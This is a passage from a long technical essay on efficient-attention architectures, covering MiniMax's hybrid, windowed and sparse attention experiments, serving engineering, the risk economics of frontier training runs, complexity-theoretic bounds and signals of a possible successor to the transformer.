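MiniMax built small tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun still didn't trust the result, because nobody knew whether the tests would predict performance at a larger scale, or what other weaknesses they missed. Finding out requires a lot of compute, because distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 52% one takes about 5,000 attempts per model, and each attempt at a long agent task can use many thousands of tokens. Sun adds that the training data keeps changing,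 and that an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result on today's.

Neither Sun nor the attention section of the technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives scores for the multi-hop weakness, so its size is unknown. The weakness also comes from one particular hybrid, which had seven linear layers for every full-attention layer and no delta rule. Kimi K3 has three linear layers for every full-attention layer, and its linear layers are better. MiniMax's experience is good evidence that standard benchmarks can miss a serious fault, but only moderate evidence against today's hybrids.

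### The failed conversion to sliding windows

In a separate experiment, MiniMax tried to save computation in M2 by limiting some of its attention to a window of recent tokens. The team made this change to a model already trained with full attention, then continued training it for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. They varied the share of windowed attention and the method of encoding positions, and tried windows both in whole layers and in some heads of each layer.

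| Test | Full attention | With windows |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| RULER, common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| MTOB, translating from a rare language with a grammar book in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, hard science questions, after fine-tuning | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, computer tasks, after fine-tuning | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| τ²-Bench retail, customer service, after fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |
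| τ²-Bench telecom, customer service, after fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The damage was mostly in long texts. *No Free Lunch*, a joint account by MiniMax and LMSYS, the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, describes every variant as extremely poor at agent tasks. The technical report's scores are more mixed, and the windowed model won two of its seven agent tests.

Sun attributes this to some attention heads specialising early in training. An induction head, for example, looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Once a window cuts such a head off from distant text, further training can hardly move its function elsewhere. The team tried to identify these heads and leave them with full attention, but couldn't find them all.

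This experiment provides little evidence about linear attention. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, confuses the two and describes MiniMax as having converted a full-attention model to Lightning Attention, but Text-01 had its linear layers from the start. The experiment isn't conclusive evidence against windows either. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that models with windows could match or beat full attention with a learned "sink", an extra term that lets an attention head ignore every token in its window. But Sun denies that sinks were M2's problem, and MiniMax had tried a version of them. A more likely reason for the different results is that Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models, didn't have to convert a finished model. The MiMo model that led the open models in September 2026 also uses windows.

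### M3 and attention that keeps its cache

MiniMax left full attention again in June 2026 with M3, this time for sparse attention rather than linear attention. M3 has about 428 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them per token, according to SemiAnalysis. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attention method. Like DeepSeek's version, it uses a small indexer to select 2,048 earlier tokens for softmax attention, but it selects them as 16 blocks of 128. The blocks are selected separately for each group of heads, and the 16 always include the block containing the current token.

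They tested this with three models of 109 billion parameters, each trained on three trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse after 2.6 trillion tokens. The loss curves of the first two were nearly identical. After extra training on long texts, the model that switched scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the full-attention model scored 72.0. The part of RULER closest to multi-hop reasoning involves following a chain of variable assignments. On that part, the model that switched scored 96.8 and the full-attention model scored 97.8.

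The conversion to sparse attention probably succeeded, where the conversion to windowed attention failed, because a specialised head can still attend to any earlier token. The indexer also learns to match the existing attention weights before it starts selecting which tokens the layer attends to, so the existing heads can keep performing the same functions.

Fast code was a large part of the work here too. If the chip handles one token at a time and loads the blocks selected for that token, it does about 16 operations per byte. Lai and colleagues instead loaded each block once and gathered all the tokens that needed it, which raises the figure to about 85. At a million tokens, the method needs 28.4 times fewer attention operations than full attention, but it processes prompts 14.2 times faster and generates text 7.6 times faster, because choosing blocks and moving data also take time.

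MiniMax kept softmax partly to reuse existing software and hardware. M3 still stores every key and value, so standard methods for managing the cache mostly still work. This design gives up the memory savings of linear attention but needs much less engineering. For a laboratory that wants to process long texts at lower cost, sparse attention is a strong competitor to version A's hybrids because it offers much of the benefit with less rebuilding.

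### What hybrids have fixed since M2

Sun also listed three problems in serving a model with linear attention: reusing earlier computation, drafting several tokens ahead, and storing the memory at low precision. Sun thought all three were solvable. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, likewise regards them as limits of the implementation rather than of the method. Engineers have since solved reuse, largely solved drafting, and made less progress on low-precision storage.

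The first is prefix caching, the reuse of results when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. A coding agent, for example, sends the same files repeatedly. With a recurrent memory, this reuse requires saved copies of the memory. At about 430 MB per copy, saving Kimi K3's memory every 128 tokens would take 3.4 TB for a million-token text. vLLM (2026) changed its software to match prefixes in small steps while saving the memory much less often. With a copy every 32,000 tokens, the same text needs about 13 GB. However, a request that shares 50,000 tokens with an earlier one may have to resume from token 32,000 and process the other 18,000 shared tokens again.

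Prefix caching was the hardest part of supporting K3, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). It now works for many hybrids, including the Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 series, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, according to LMCache's *Hybrid Attention Models*. Scholak had argued that prefix caching wipes out the savings of efficient attention. It does so for much of the work of reading a prompt, but a full-attention model still has to store the whole cache and read it again for every token it generates.

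In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large model checks them. When the large model rejects a token, a transformer deletes the entries from that token onward from its cache. A recurrent model has already mixed the rejected tokens into its memory, so it has to restore an earlier copy. Saving the memory after every drafted token makes this possible, but it moves so much data that, according to *ReplaySSM*, vLLM's implementation was slower than ordinary generation when it served many users at once.

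ReplaySSM instead keeps the recent inputs and recalculates the memory from them. For one head in Kimi K3, each input is 385 numbers (a key, a value, a list of decay rates and a write strength), while the memory is 16,384. With this method and a specially trained draft model, LMSYS (2026) raised K3's speed for a single user from about 113 to 423 tokens per second. The gain should be smaller for a busy service, where the chip has less spare capacity for checking drafts.

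Linear attention's recurrent memory is harder to store at low precision than cached keys are, because a rounding error in the memory stays there and mixes with later updates, while an error in a cached key affects only that key. K3's serving code therefore still holds the memory in 32-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis calculates that generating a token takes about 0.9 operations per byte of memory traffic, far below the 300 needed to use an H100 fully. Sixteen-bit storage would roughly halve the traffic, so linear attention could still get somewhat faster.

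New ways of serving models also keep creating work for alternatives to the transformer. Large providers often read prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, which means sending the model's memory between them. vLLM could already do this for transformers, but Lucchesi and Hu (2026), in *Disaggregated Serving for Hybrid SSM Models in vLLM*, had to extend it for hybrids because the two kinds of layer store different data in different layouts. A new type of memory would require this work again. That is a bigger obstacle for version B or C than for version A, for which much of the software now exists.

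A laboratory can get better software by copying vLLM's code, but it still can't be sure that its tests would reveal the next hidden weakness.

### The price of a lost run

A simple calculation shows why a laboratory might refuse a design that is probably better. Suppose that a frontier run costs $500 million and that a challenger promises a 1.3-fold gain in compute efficiency. If it works, the laboratory gets a model that would have cost $650 million as a transformer, a benefit of $150 million. If it fails, the laboratory has to repeat the run with a transformer and loses $500 million. With a chance of failure p, the expected value in millions is:

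150(1 − p) − 500p

This is positive only if p is below 23%. A failure also delays the laboratory. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a laboratory that loses three months needs about 1.5 times as much compute to regain its position, which costs another $250 million. The highest acceptable chance of failure then drops to 17%.

| Case | Benefit if it works | Loss if it fails | Chance of failure | Expected value |
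|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold gain, no delay | $150M | $500M | 20% | +$20M |
| 1.3-fold gain, three-month delay | $150M | $750M | 20% | −$30M |
| Gain turns out to be 1.16-fold, same delay | $80M | $750M | 20% | −$86M |
| 1.3-fold gain, same delay, after a $5M pilot that halves the risk | $150M | $750M | 10% | +$55M |
| 1.3-fold gain, same delay, and $150M saved in serving | $300M | $750M | 20% | +$90M |

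The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A moderate gain in training efficiency isn't worth a one-in-five risk of losing the run. Large savings in serving can justify that risk, which fits the spread of hybrids among models for long texts. The transformer itself would easily have been worth the risk in 2017, when a run was cheap and the gain was probably more than tenfold.

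The pilot looks like an excellent investment, but only if it finds the faults that matter. MiniMax's 28-billion-parameter test didn't reveal the multi-hop weakness, and the company's reinforcement-learning problems appeared after pretraining. A pilot is much more useful if it includes long agent tasks and a short round of reinforcement learning. The loss in the table is a worst case, because a laboratory may notice a fault early or repair it, as MiniMax did with M1.

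### Cheaper ways to switch

A hybrid lowers the risk because its full-attention layers limit the damage if the new layers have a weakness. Each successful release also makes the next developer's decision easier. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026) describes a model with three KDA layers for every full-attention layer, the ratio Moonshot had already used. Its developers tested KDA against Gated DeltaNet in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and found that KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised MMLU-Pro scores by five points. Both kinds of linear layer already had a record in large models, so the developers took a much smaller risk than MiniMax did with Text-01.

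Converting a finished model is cheaper still, because the developer replaces some or all of the attention layers, keeps the other weights, and trains only a little more. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, the stage after the switch used 400 billion of three trillion tokens, or 13%. The same share of a $500 million run would be about $67 million. If the conversion has an 80% chance of saving $150 million in serving costs, the expected saving is $53 million after subtracting the cost of conversion. A failed conversion would lose only the $67 million, because the original model would still work.

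Conversions can be much shorter. *Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes one that used only five billion tokens to turn Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter transformer, into a hybrid with two new layers for every full-attention layer. The hybrid was competitive on standard benchmarks, but most of those use short texts, on which MiniMax's windowed models also did well.

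Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron automates the choice of where to keep full attention, which MiniMax couldn't work out by hand. Scholak explains that it trains a network in which every layer can switch between several kinds of attention, then searches for the best arrangement. Three full-attention, seven windowed and 26 linear layers can be arranged in about 30.5 billion ways. The four-billion-parameter version beat Qwen3-1.7B while generating text 21 times faster at 64,000 tokens. However, Qwen3-1.7B is less than half its size, and nobody had shown that the search works in a model as large as M2.

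Brumby-14B, which Manifest AI released in October 2025, replaces every attention layer in Qwen3-14B with a recurrent one. Manifest AI put the cost of the retraining at $4,000, which would buy roughly 1,900 chip-hours at the price MiniMax paid, about $2 an hour. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the retraining took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Qwen3-14B's original training, on 36 trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

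Brumby therefore inherits about 99.9% of its training from a transformer. It starts with Qwen's tokenizer, word vectors and feed-forward layers, and so with most of the facts and skills Qwen had learned. The new layers mainly had to learn to deliver information in a form the rest of the network could already use. The conversion is evidence that recurrent layers can take over much of attention's work in a finished model, but it is very little evidence that a model without attention could learn the same things from scratch for a similar price. The $4,000 covers only the conversion.

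Conversion could still decide version B, because the compute condition covers all the compute used to train the model, including compute used before the switch. A laboratory could therefore meet that condition by converting one of its largest transformers, without risking a frontier run on a model that lacks full attention. The converted model would also have to score close to the best, including on long tasks, and no conversion that removes all attention over distant text has come near that.

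## Is the transformer a local or a global optimum?

Engineering risk can keep a better architecture out of the largest models for years, but this matters only if one exists. A design is a local optimum if no small change improves it, and a global optimum if no other design beats it. (People who call the transformer a "local minimum" mean the same as a local optimum, because training tries to minimise the loss.) If the transformer is a global optimum, version B will never come true. If it is only a local optimum, a better design exists, and the open question is how soon somebody will find it.

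A design can be a local or global optimum only for a particular objective, body of data, type of hardware and scale. The LSTM is a better design than the transformer below about 10¹³ FLOP, according to the curves of Gundlach and colleagues. ConvNets beat vision transformers when both were trained on 1.3 million images, but vision transformers did better with 300 million. A hybrid that barely improves on full attention in training can be far cheaper to run in a million-token conversation.

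Strictly speaking, the 2017 transformer isn't a local optimum, since a better activation function improves it. The question worth testing is whether such improvements are approaching the best possible design, or only the best one reachable through small changes.

### A record that fits both

Both hypotheses predict years of small gains and failed rivals. If the transformer is a global optimum, rivals fail because nothing better exists. If it is a local optimum, small changes still fail, and the very different designs that would beat it may be so rare that nobody has tried one properly.

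By mid-2023 researchers had published more than 80 papers on cheaper attention, and none of the proposals had displaced full attention in the leading models. If better designs exist and one such proposal in a thousand is good enough to win, the probability that 80 independent proposals all fail is 92%. Someone who began with even odds that the transformer is a global optimum should then move only to 52%. If one proposal in 20 is good enough, the probability of 80 failures is under 2%, and the same person should move to 98%. We can't tell from the record which figure is right. The 80 attempts also shared many ideas, so they are weaker evidence than 80 independent failures would be.

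A recent result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, is a warning about this kind of evidence. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had improved it only slightly. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft that cites this lack of progress as a reason to believe that no method is much faster, while noting that it isn't mathematical evidence. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) then presented a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Anthropic's model Claude had found it by adapting a matrix-multiplication algorithm from 1982. The two researchers had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed.

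For a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1%, ignoring constant factors. The long record of failed attempts to improve on the old method was therefore poor evidence that it was optimal, though nobody has yet beaten it by much. Similarly, a successor to the transformer could exist and use known techniques, but improve on it too little to justify a switch.

### Fixed memory and exact recall

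Theoretical results can apply to designs that nobody has built. The clearest one concerns recurrent models, which must fit everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves that such a model cannot copy arbitrarily long random text. A memory of b bits has 2ᵇ possible states, while there are Dⁿ texts of n tokens from a vocabulary of D. The model can copy at most one text per state, so its success rate on random texts is at most 2ᵇ/Dⁿ. This limit does not apply to a transformer, because its cache grows with the text.

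The limit is real, but only very long contexts would reach it. The 32-layer example model from the start has 8.4 MB of linear-attention memory, or 67 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries 17 bits, so that memory could in principle hold almost four million tokens. The bit count therefore doesn't rule out perfect copying at a million tokens, even for this modest model. In practice, copying depends on how much of the memory a trained model can use.

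*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured this by giving small models lists of random pairs and asking for the second item of a pair when the first reappeared. The number of pairs a model could recall grew in proportion to its memory, at about one pair for every 32 stored numbers. Each answer was one of 4,096 possible tokens, or 12 bits, so a stored number held about 0.4 bits of retrievable information, although it normally takes up 16 or 32 bits. From this ratio, adjusted for a larger vocabulary, the paper predicted that one layer with about 130,000 stored numbers could recall roughly 3,600 pairs. After training on 4,096 pairs, a layer of this size recalled 3,442 with the delta rule and 3,018 with plain linear attention.

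Ordinary language models use much less of this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, changing only the attention layers. On most tokens, the loss was 0.02 lower with Kimi Delta Attention than with softmax attention. On the second word of a rare pair that had already occurred in the text, it was 0.12 higher, or 0.33 higher when the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back. Only 1.7% of tokens were of this kind, so training does little to correct the weakness.

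They then changed the last 20% of training by repeating sentences within a text and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context. Together, these changes closed the long-distance gap to a softmax model with standard training, but made general language modeling slightly worse. The experiment is small, and the softmax model was not trained with the same changes, but the result suggests that part of the recurrent models' disadvantage comes from the training recipe. If so, the transformer's lead comes partly from the combination of its architecture and its usual training.

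Written reasoning doesn't remove the memory limit. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that a recurrent model whose memory grows much more slowly than the text cannot reliably look up an association or decide whether a graph is a tree, even if it writes out intermediate steps. With one attention layer added and enough written steps, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The second result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The paper is evidence against version B, but it gives no reason to prefer a pure transformer to a hybrid.

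Arda and colleagues found tasks that favor each side. They measured regret, the total excess error compared with the best possible predictor. When a model had to find an earlier item by its content, linear attention of any fixed depth accumulated regret at a constant rate, however wide it was. Softmax attention avoided this by concentrating its weight on the right item. But when a model had to keep a running estimate as evidence arrived, a one-layer state space model did better than one-layer linear attention because it could give recent evidence more weight. Since language needs both abilities, a model that combines softmax attention with state space layers could beat either design alone.

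### Tracking a state through many steps

Transformers also have a theoretical weakness, which can be illustrated by the task of working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of swaps. A classical recurrent network can store the current arrangement, one of 120, and update it after each swap. A transformer has to combine all the swaps within a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

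*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. The cup problem lies outside TC⁰, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than another class called NC¹. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) showed that Mamba and similar models have the same limit. The simple updates that let these models train in parallel also restrict what they can track, so a recurrent state alone isn't enough to solve the cup problem.

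A small change to the delta rule can help linear RNNs track state. For example, a model could track whether a text contains an odd or even number of ones by keeping a single number and flipping its sign each time it reads a one. The delta rule multiplies the old content stored under a key by 1 − β, which can't be negative if the write strength β lies between zero and one. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended the range of β to two in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, which makes a factor of −1 possible.

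Transformers can get around this limit by writing down the arrangement after each swap, so that each new step needs only the last arrangement and one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for tasks of this kind, in which a fixed set of states changes by fixed rules, a number of written steps proportional to the length of the input is enough. A later result doesn't need the assumption about circuit classes. According to *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026), Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, L, can apply L functions in sequence only if it gets much wider as the text grows, and that written reasoning gives an advantage.

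Leading models already reason in writing, so they can solve such problems despite this weakness, but they use more tokens and time to do it. A challenger that tracked states internally would need fewer tokens and less time on some tasks, especially long programs and simulations. That advantage would hardly show in the average loss on web text.

### The quadratic lower bound after October 2026

Another argument for the transformer is that any method that needs less computation than attention must give something up. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that computing attention takes roughly quadratic time if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. It implies that when each condition may involve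 enough variables, no method is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ settings.

SETH is false. The October paper by Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths, but not the one about satisfiability. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a much faster algorithm for satisfiability with conditions of any fixed size. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that such an algorithm refutes both SETH and the weaker exponential time hypothesis. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation. Earlier in 2026, Dubach had written that the transformer has a ceiling and that "the ceiling is proved", citing Keles and colleagues among others. With SETH refuted, the claim that the ceiling is proved no longer has the basis Dubach gave for it.

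The lower bound may still be true, because it also follows from a weaker assumption, the orthogonal vectors conjecture. The orthogonal vectors problem gives two lists of n vectors made of zeros and ones, and asks whether some vector from one list and some vector from the other have no ones in the same position. The conjecture is that solving this takes nearly n² steps. SETH implies the conjecture, but the conjecture could be true even if SETH is false. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) describes the conjecture as still open and proves a version of it for constant-depth circuits. This proof is only limited support, because ordinary algorithms are much less restricted than such circuits.

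*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows how a fast method for attention could be used to quickly find each query's largest dot product with any key. Huang and Chen multiply the queries by a factor β and use the keys as the values. The dot product of the output with the original query is then a weighted average of that query's dot products with the keys. For n keys, this average is at most (ln n)/β below the largest dot product. With a million keys and a β of 30, the error is at most 0.46, so if the dot products are whole numbers, rounding recovers the exact maximum. Under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, attention therefore takes nearly quadratic time whenever the dimension of the keys grows with the length of the text, even very slowly.

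Attention is already subquadratic in a technical sense, but this makes no practical difference. For a fixed key length d, Huang and Chen's algorithm has exponent 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. For keys of length 128, the exponent is 1.97. At a million tokens, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of at most 1.5, and the formula leaves out other factors that would probably cancel the saving.

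All of these bounds concern computing softmax attention exactly or nearly exactly on the hardest inputs. They don't apply to linear attention, which computes something else. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, claimed more broadly that no subquadratic model can, in general, do certain tasks, such as finding the most similar pair among many documents. Their result also relies on conjectures of this type, and it doesn't show that users often need to solve the hardest cases in a single pass. A subquadratic model could reread the text several times when a task requires it.

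Ding gives a bound for sparse attention that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture and applies to average inputs. In the test problem, the model must work out an address from bits spread over the whole text, then look up the entry at that address. Two layers of full attention can do this perfectly, but if each query selects too few tokens and the vector at each position holds little information, sparse attention of a fixed depth does barely better than guessing on long enough texts. Ding suggests this may help explain why open models have fallen further behind closed ones.

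The same paper gives conditions under which sparse attention succeeds, and current models meet them easily. With 2,048 selected tokens, two sparse layers can solve the problem on an input of about two million bits if each position can hold 2,048 bits. A vector of 7,168 numbers at 16 bits each has 56 times that capacity. K3.1 Pro has 24 sparse layers, and its second place on the Artificial Analysis index in October is also some evidence against Ding's explanation. And no one outside the closed laboratories knows whether their models use sparse attention too.

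### One family of designs

Treating attention and recurrence as rivals also hides how close they are. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced Mamba-2, proved that certain state space models compute the same thing as a form of attention. Take a memory that shrinks by a factor aₜ at each step and then adds the new entry:

Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Applying the rule repeatedly and collecting the terms gives:

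oₜ = Σᵢ (aᵢ₊₁ ⋯ aₜ)(qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ

The result, like attention's output, is a weighted sum over earlier tokens. Each weight is a dot product multiplied by the decay accumulated since that token. With a constant decay of 0.9 per step, a token three steps back keeps 73% of its weight.

Attention and state space models are equivalent only when attention has no softmax, so Dubach's description of them as "two views of the same computation" is too broad. The recall results depend on this difference. Dao and Gu's proof doesn't show that Mamba-2 can match a transformer at scale.

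Designers can move gradually from full-attention layers to linear ones, through hybrids of the two, by changing the decay, the write rule or the share of softmax layers. This weakens the case for treating the two types as separate optima. In the Kimi Linear experiments, loss was lowest at about three linear layers for every full-attention layer, so at least in that test, the pure transformer wasn't the best even among similar designs. Some way of looking up earlier tokens exactly is a more plausible candidate for a lasting optimum than the whole transformer, and every leading open model still has one.

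### What architecture searches have found

Automated search could in principle find a design far from the transformer that people overlook. *The Evolved Transformer* (So et al., 2019) started with the transformer and used a program to mutate it, keeping the variants that translated English into German best. The winner added convolutions and parallel branches. At about seven million parameters, it beat the transformer by 0.7 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and it matched the original large transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. When Narang and colleagues later tested it in their own codebase, it did slightly worse than the unmodified transformer.

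*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave the search program more freedom by letting it rearrange basic mathematical operations. The program again started from a transformer, and it tested changes on small language models. Of the many changes it found, two mattered most. One squares the output of the activation function in the feed-forward part, and the other uses a short convolution to blend each query, key and value with those of the tokens just before it. At 1.9 billion parameters, the resulting model needed about a third of a transformer's training compute to reach the same performance on tasks with one example in the prompt. Nvidia later used the squared activation in its Nemotron-4 models, and Kimi K3's linear layers contain similar short convolutions. But softmax attention stayed in place throughout.

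In 2025 language models began to run such searches. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) had AI agents propose, program and test variations on DeltaNet, a linear-attention design. The agents ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU hours, and the paper counts 106 of the resulting designs as improvements on existing linear models. The search used models of about 20 million parameters and later tests went up to about 340 million, so the results don't show whether the gains would hold at larger scale.

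A 2026 example is AutoResearch, a short program by Andrej Karpathy that lets an agent edit training code, run a five-minute experiment and keep what works. Dubach reports that it found about 20 improvements to code Karpathy had already tuned heavily, and that on larger models they cut by 11% the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance. Google's AlphaEvolve made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened the whole training by 1%. Both results show there was still room for improvement near an existing design, but neither system replaced that design.

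| Search | Starting point | Largest test | Did the gain last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer, 2019 | Transformer | About 200 million parameters | Not in a later independent test |
| Primer, 2021 | Transformer | 1.9 billion | Yes at that size, and later models use parts of it |
| AI agents, 2025 | DeltaNet | About 340 million | Unknown at larger scale |
| AutoResearch, 2026 | Tuned GPT-2-style code | Somewhat larger than in the search | Yes, over a small range |

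Each search began with a successful design and kept changes that improved it immediately. This method is good at finding small improvements but bad at finding designs that need several changes together before any of them helps. The searches therefore tested whether the transformer and DeltaNet are local optima, and found that both could still be improved slightly. They provide almost no evidence about whether the transformer is a global optimum.

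A wider search need not be expensive. The larger transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, which is about 16 hours on one H100 at 40% of its top speed. At $2 an hour, training a thousand very different designs with that much compute each would cost about $32,000, or $320,000 if their code ran ten times slower. A design that beat the transformer by as much as the transformer beat the LSTM in 2017 should stand out at that scale. It is harder to define a search space that contains such a design and to tune each candidate well enough to recognise it.

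### Jones, Kaiser and Altman

Two of the transformer's eight inventors took opposite sides on this question in 2026. Llion Jones, a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, said the transformer may be a very successful local minimum. Łukasz Kaiser, who later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, defended the architecture.

The history of the LSTM supports Jones's view. Thousands of variations had failed to beat it clearly by 2017, and the transformer, which did, was outside the space those searches covered. Jones's view also explains why a successor might look unpromising at first, since it would compete with an architecture that has had nine years of tuning. But the inventor of any design that doesn't work could give the same explanation, so it isn't evidence for a particular challenger.

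Kaiser's side has the better record of predictions. Since at least 2020, people have expected the transformer to reach its limits, but researchers have kept adapting it with the most useful ideas from rival architectures. Written reasoning got around the limit on sequential steps, sparse attention reduced the compute needed for long texts, and mixture-of-experts reduced the compute needed for larger models. An architecture that can be modified this much may never need to be replaced entirely.

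The disagreement is partly about what counts as a transformer. If a hybrid with three quarters linear layers is still a transformer, then the transformer is very hard to beat, because most successful rivals will become parts of it. If only the 2017 design counts, developers have already improved on it. Both men also have professional reasons for their views, since Sakana AI develops alternatives and OpenAI's products are based on the transformer.

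Dubach quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a room of students to expect another architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". This implies that Altman thinks the transformer is only a local optimum. His prediction includes no date or specific design, so it should hardly change a forecast for 2030. Altman may know of unpublished research at OpenAI, but a remark meant to encourage students is weak evidence of it.

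The size of the predicted gain matters more than who predicted it. By 2017, an LSTM probably needed well over ten times as much compute as a transformer to match its performance, while the measured compute gains of hybrids over the transformer are mostly between 1.2 and 2 times. Kimi K3 is therefore not the successor Altman described, and version A could come true without such a successor.

### Observations that would tell the two apart

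More failed variations on the transformer won't settle the matter. The useful observations are those that the two hypotheses predict differently.

| Observation | If a much better design exists elsewhere | If exact lookup by attention belongs to the best design |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that start from very different designs | Some end at a design that beats attention | Most reinvent a way to compare tokens directly |
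| Share of softmax layers in the best hybrids | Falls towards zero | Settles at a small but stable level |
| Large recurrent models with extra training in recall | Catch up without losing ground elsewhere | Improve, but at a growing cost |
| Matched runs over a thousandfold range of compute | A distant design gains on the transformer | Every rival's gain stays flat or shrinks |

Some evidence on the share of softmax layers favors keeping attention. InclusionAI went from seven linear layers per attention layer to five when it adopted a better linear mechanism, although one might have expected the improvement to let it use fewer attention layers. But the two models differ greatly in size, and one company's choice can't establish a trend.

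Lindqvist and Orvieto's recall training suggests the opposite, and it would be the easiest test to extend. Somebody could train a recurrent model and a transformer, each with seven billion parameters, on the same recall-heavy data from the start, then compare them on texts of 100,000 tokens or more. Training each on two trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or roughly $240,000 of chip time at the price and speed used above. If the recurrent model did about as well as the transformer on recall and multi-hop reasoning, the main theoretical objection to version B would lose most of its practical force.

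## Signals of a coming change and how much each should count

Most news about new architectures is much less informative than the recall experiment would be. A signal's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the signal if a change is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if one isn't. Start-ups that promise to replace the transformer would appear in either case, so the appearance of another has a ratio close to one.

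The table ranks signals by how much they should raise the probability of version A, a competitive hybrid at frontier scale by the end of 2030. A signal counts as a false alarm if frontier adoption didn't follow it. Most of these signals have occurred only once or twice, so the likelihood ratios are judgements. The lead times depend heavily on Kimi K3, the closest case to frontier adoption so far.

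| Signal | Threshold | Lead time | False alarms so far | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Better scaling exponent, reproduced by a second group | Gap larger than both groups' errors, over a thousandfold range of compute | 1 to 3 years | No case yet | 4 |
| 2. Matched win at large compute | 10²³ FLOP per model, texts of 128,000 tokens, reinforcement learning included | 9 months to 2 years | MiniMax's narrower tests before Text-01 | 2.5 |
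| 3. One laboratory keeps the design for a second generation | New main training run, at least half the layers | 0 to 2 years | Alibaba and InclusionAI, outcome still open | 2 |
| 4. A second leading laboratory adopts it | Main model of an unrelated developer, confirmed by weights or documents | 6 to 18 months | One near miss, Z.ai | 2 |
| 5. New chips | A major chip maker adds hardware for recurrent layers | 2 to 3 years | No case yet | 1.5 |
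| 6. Serving software | Prefix caching, speculative decoding and split serving all work by default | Up to 9 months | Common | 1.3 |
| 7. Price or context length of a closed model | Time per token stays nearly flat up to a million tokens | None, since the design is already in use | Common | 1.2 |
| 8. Small-model papers | Independent replication above one billion parameters | 3 to 6 years | Nearly all of the 80 or more by mid-2023 | 1.1 |
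| 9. Announcements, funding, famous researchers | Published weights or scaling curves | Unknown | Almost every case | 1.05 |

### The strong signals

A better scaling exponent should count most because its value grows with every increase in compute, so a laboratory couldn't ignore it for long. A second group has to find the same exponent, since uneven tuning can distort a scaling curve. The signal may also come late, as when Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's advantage over the LSTM in 2025, eight years after the transformer appeared. The smaller exponent of MiniMax's hybrid would have been a useful warning nine months before the company went back to full attention.

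No published comparison seems to fully meet the threshold for a matched win. Zhang and colleagues' Kimi Linear experiments covered short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning, but each model used only about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. Merrill and colleagues used ten times as much for Olmo Hybrid, but their long-text results stop at 64,000 tokens. MiniMax's comparison before Text-01 relied on standard benchmarks, which did not reveal the weakness in multi-hop reasoning.

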